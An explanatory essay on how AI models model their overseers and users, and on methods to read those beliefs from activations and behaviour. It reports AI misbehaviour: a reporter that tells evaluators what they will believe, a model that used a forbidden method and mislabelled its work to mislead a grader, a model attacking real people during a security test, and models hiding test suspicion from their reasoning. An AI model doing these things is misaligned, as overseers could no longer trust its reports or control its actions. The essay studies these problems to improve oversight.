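The people who supervise a model read and rate its replies, so the model can form a picture of an overseer as it does of any other user. If that picture includes what the overseer will believe, training can produce a model whose answers look right to the overseer even when they are wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions would leave the camera still showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. To forecast the video correctly in these cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The designers therefore add a second part, the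 *reporter*, which reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person who saw the actions and the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and the training cases are too simple for that to happen. If the people who label the cases do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

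### Would a summary of the evaluator be enough?

A full human simulator needs a detailed model of people to predict what they would conclude from what they see. The direct translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising complexity to favour the translator, but they give a case where this fails. The simulator's size depends only on how people reason, while the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts diverge from human ones. If the predictor represented the world as atoms, reporting how many people are in the room would require a long translation.

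The report also considers penalising reporters that depend on the predicted video, because a human simulator needs information about what the person will see. The counterexample is a reporter that answers "yes" once it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If a skilled thief has already tampered with the camera, the second condition holds, and the reporter can answer before working out whether the theft takes place.

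This shortcut can work with only the fact that people trust the camera. A summary of evaluators' blind spots can therefore be enough to mislead them, at least when their mistakes follow a simple pattern. Suppose evaluators accept what the video shows in 98 of 100 cases and notice a shadow in the wrong place in the other two. A reporter that always goes by the video matches 98 of their answers, so simulating how people notice shadows would let it match at most two more.

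An AI system may not need any picture of its evaluator to mislead them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. Trial and error is enough to produce this behaviour, as it is on the approval route to manipulation.

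The difference matters most when oversight changes. If the designers add a second camera, a reporter that relies on a fixed blind spot will start giving answers that people can see are wrong, and training can correct them. A reporter that simulates people could account for the new camera immediately.

### Correcting feedback with a model of the evaluator

Lang and Forré propose using a model of the evaluator to improve oversight. If trainers know that an evaluator believed the robot was holding the ball, they can credit the praise to grasping and not to hovering. In simplified form, their theory compares two sums over the features of a behaviour:

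true value = Σ (how far the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

feedback = Σ (how far the evaluator believes it is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

Suppose the evaluator values a grasp at 1 and closeness to the ball at 0. A hand hovering in front of the ball has a true value of 0, but the evaluator believes the hand is both close to the ball and grasping it, so the feedback is 1. Ordinary training would assign hovering a value of 1.

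Knowing what the evaluator believes isn't always enough to determine what they value. If the evaluator thinks the robot has grasped the ball every time the hand is close, the feedback shows only that the two features are worth 1 together. Feedback on a video in which the hand is close but plainly empty would separate their values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur.

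Nobody has an exact list of the features an evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré therefore require only a model flexible enough to represent the evaluator's actual beliefs. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. One drawback is that a representation good enough for trainers to see where evaluators go wrong would also contain much of what a human simulator needs.

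### When the model recognises its user

An overseer may also be someone whose name the model recognises. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether models treat recognisable people differently. *User awareness* here means that a model infers who it is talking to and uses that inference. Coding agents often receive identifying information automatically. Claude Code, for example, includes the email address of the user's Anthropic account in the model's input.

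The researchers gave Claude 280 identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each came with an email address and a note giving a name and an employer or job. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous people.

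For each user identity, Claude then received about 100 items from each of four tasks, all unrelated to who was asking.

- **Predicting its own behaviour.** Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma, then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way.
- **Estimating its ability.** Claude gave the probability that it could solve a very hard question.
- **Grading.** Claude scored an AI's answer from 1 to 10.
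- **Borderline requests.** Claude responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

When the user was someone well known in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimate of its ability was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Claude also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas. Invented colleagues of these people had similar but smaller effects. Claude refused borderline requests from well-known AI people about as often as those from anyone else.

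The effects were much larger for a few individuals than these averages suggest. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range of ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, while suspicion rose by 14 points for the linguist Emily Bender. The suspicion figures are less precise, because chance typically moves an identity's rate by nearly 3 points, compared with less than half a point for confidence. AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places when ranked by overall effect, with Askell and Ryan Greenblatt producing the largest shifts. Zhong and colleagues stress that the results describe how a model responds to a name and imply nothing about the person.

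The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and significantly lower in 16. Grades fell in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the answer. No model shifted significantly the other way, and the shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models.

How often models mentioned the user in their reasoning did change. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent. For closed models the researchers sometimes saw only a summary of the reasoning, so part of the fall may come from what the summaries left out. Still, an overseer who reads only a new model's reasoning would miss most of these shifts.

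The shifts are mostly too small to do harm, but they matter because safety tests often use invented names and companies. If a model behaves differently with people it recognises, those tests could miss the difference.

### A person or a name?

The results could mean that Claude works out how Askell would react to an overconfident answer. They could also mean that her name, which is associated with careful, self-critical text about AI, makes such text more likely in the reply.

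Several details favour the association. Turning off Claude's written reasoning left about four-fifths of the average effect on confidence, and Askell's effect barely changed, so her effect doesn't depend on a written forecast of her reaction. The identities of well-known people in AI also mostly moved all the answers together. If Claude were predicting reactions, we would expect the identity to matter a lot for some questions and not at all for others, because no one cares equally about everything. Only 13 of the 100 dilemmas reliably changed rank, and only one of the 100 borderline requests did so for refusals. Grading was the main exception, with 28 of 100 items reliably changing rank when the researchers quoted the answer directly.

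A repeat of the experiment on GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion. Safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Askell fell to 45th and Eliezer Yudkowsky came first. Angel Diaz, a made-up person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second. Diaz has no published views to draw on, so the name and employer must have been enough to produce the high rank. That rank could be a fluke, since Diaz is only one of 280 identities.

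None of this rules out a simulation, since a hidden forecast could also make Claude more cautious in general. A better test would use two well-known people who would object to different answers, and check whether each person changes Claude's replies only on the questions that person cares about.

Even if recognition is only an association, it changes how much information about its user a model can draw on. For most users, a chatbot has only a few messages and perhaps some stored notes. For a researcher with a long public record, an email address may let it draw on years of their writing in its training data. Such researchers are also more likely than most people to oversee AI.

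### Deciding whether the user is real

When a model infers that it is probably being tested, it is also inferring that its user is probably a researcher with a script rather than someone with a real problem. If it behaves better for researchers than for real users, the test will make it look safer than it is.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic on how often models do act on it. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse than it otherwise would have.

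Mistaking real people for part of a simulation can be more dangerous than the opposite mistake. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its belief about whether the targets were real therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and an overseer who corrected only that belief might not have prevented the one in July.

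### Describing activations in words

Tests of AI systems before release indicate that several of the properties that let overseers monitor them are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Since models also mention less of what they infer about users in their reasoning, overseers need ways of reading it from activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the squared distance between the original h and the rebuilt version:

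loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean h‖²

This score is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activations and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of the main training and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbalizer trains without labels for which descriptions are correct. Its reward depends on recovering the activations, not on convincing a person, which removes one source of the human-simulator problem. But the two copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote after reading the text, so the descriptions may start out close to what any reader would guess.

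The method has uncovered at least one mistaken picture of a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before replying, the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

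The descriptions also reveal suspicions of testing that are missing from the model's written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each transcript across 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned it. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate of suspicion, as expected if the descriptions track the model's beliefs.

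In one case involving an overseer, Claude Mythos Preview used a method during training that its instructions had ruled out, then labelled its work as if it had complied. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the label as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor misleading it. The model may have represented something like a forecast of the grader's reaction, but a single case can't show that it compared how the grader would react to different labels.

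Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether Opus 4.6 acts on its beliefs about grading. They asked it for an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the description of its activations to replace "reward" with "penalty", converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model by the difference, after which it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the set-up is fragile, and they did not reproduce the result with the public version of the model.

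The method's main weakness is that its descriptions often contain false details about the text, such as a quotation that isn't there, although the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. The measurements aren't calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so covering every token of a long conversation is impractical.

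The researchers also did not compare their results with those of a language model that only reads the conversation. They acknowledge that such a model would probably do well on their accuracy tests, which include identifying a user's gender or occupation.

### A short list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) makes readings of a model's activations easier to check. An encoder learns 32,768 concepts and reduces the activations at each token to the 16 most active. A decoder then answers questions about the model from those concepts alone, so an inspector can trace an answer back to particular concepts. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't choose concepts to fit the answer someone is looking for.

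The team trained the decoder on 78 user attributes from the Transluce data on revealed beliefs, then tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of the training. It did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that used the full activations. In one example, the model had been instructed that the user was a woman, but the decoder received only the activations from her question about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words such as "her" and "girl".

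The concepts can be hard to interpret, though. For a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". In another test, the decoder often attributed a model's refusals to worries about legal liability. A matching concept was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description covered full stops and references to future events as well as legal matters, so it is only weak evidence for the decoder's explanation.

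The short list can also leave out too much. In one test of whether the decoder detected that a user had tricked the model, its success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the limit on the list. Training data beyond about 100 million tokens helped little. All the results come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Inferring the picture from behaviour

An overseer without access to activations can still learn about a model's picture of its user from the model's choices. If an assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food for its user when nobody has mentioned a diet, it has probably stored that the user is vegetarian. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of inference as an attack, in which an outsider who deals with someone's AI agent works out what the agent has stored about that person.

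Across four benchmarks, the method recovered stored information with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best existing method. On three commercial memory services, it scored 0.500 and the best existing method scored 0.180, but this test used only 20 invented users per service.

An auditor could use the same principle to check what an agent assumes about its users. Like the revealed beliefs that Transluce measured, the results would concern information the agent acts on. But the auditor would miss assumptions that never affect the agent's choices, or that affect them only in situations the auditor hasn't tried.

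Users could do some of the checking themselves. An interface such as the TalkTuner dashboard shows people what the model assumes about them, and they know better than any auditor whether those assumptions are right. They may still not know how an assumption affects the replies.

### Which methods could catch a forecast?

All of these methods can find a summary of the user, because the summary is present whenever the model relies on it. But a forecast computed on demand may exist only briefly, at a few tokens, and may concern a reply that the model never gives.

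| Method | Finding a summary | Finding a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard for users | Yes, for the traits it displays | No, unless developers add probes for expected reactions |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Yes | Perhaps, if someone trains the decoder to answer questions about reactions |
| Natural language autoencoders | Yes, though details may be wrong | Perhaps, if applied at the right token |
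| Inference from behaviour | Only what affects the model's choices | Its effects, but not the forecast itself |

Natural language autoencoders look the most promising, because an inspector doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. They can already detect some plans. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, their descriptions showed a plan to end on "rabbit". Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the descriptions and steering the model accordingly changed the rhyme about half the time.

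An inspector could likewise edit a description that says Biscuit's owner is panicking, but might have trouble finding the right token. In one evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet even the descriptions of the tokens next to that remark showed no sign of the suspicion.

Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the forecast is. As in the worked example of the vet's written report, an auditor could vary circumstances that change the user's likely reaction but not the summary. If the replies kept changing to suit that reaction, a summary alone would not explain the changes. The auditor would still not know whether the model was forecasting reactions to help users or to manipulate them, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test.

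### The privacy cost

Inspecting a model's picture of its users can expose guesses about things they may never have disclosed. A model might infer from someone's questions that they are pregnant, in debt or gay. An audit turns that inference from activations nobody reads into text that someone can store, leak or demand in court. The text may also be wrong, because a method that produces false details about a passage could also produce a false diagnosis of its author.

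Information about users can leak even if nobody inspects it. Li and colleagues recovered stored facts from how the agents acted on them, without seeing any records. Filtering the agents' replies left much of the information recoverable, and stricter controls also made the agents less useful.

Showing an inference only to the user it concerns exposes the least information, although even that could cause harm on a shared computer. For audits by anyone else, a narrow check is less intrusive than an open description. For example, a probe that detects only whether the model represents its user as an evaluator reveals nothing about the user's health. But a narrow check finds only what its designers thought to look for, and nobody at Anthropic would have thought to test whether Claude represented an English speaker as secretly Russian. Auditors could compromise by using open descriptions on test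 conversations and on chats from people who have agreed to it, then running narrow checks on everyone else's chats for the problems they found.
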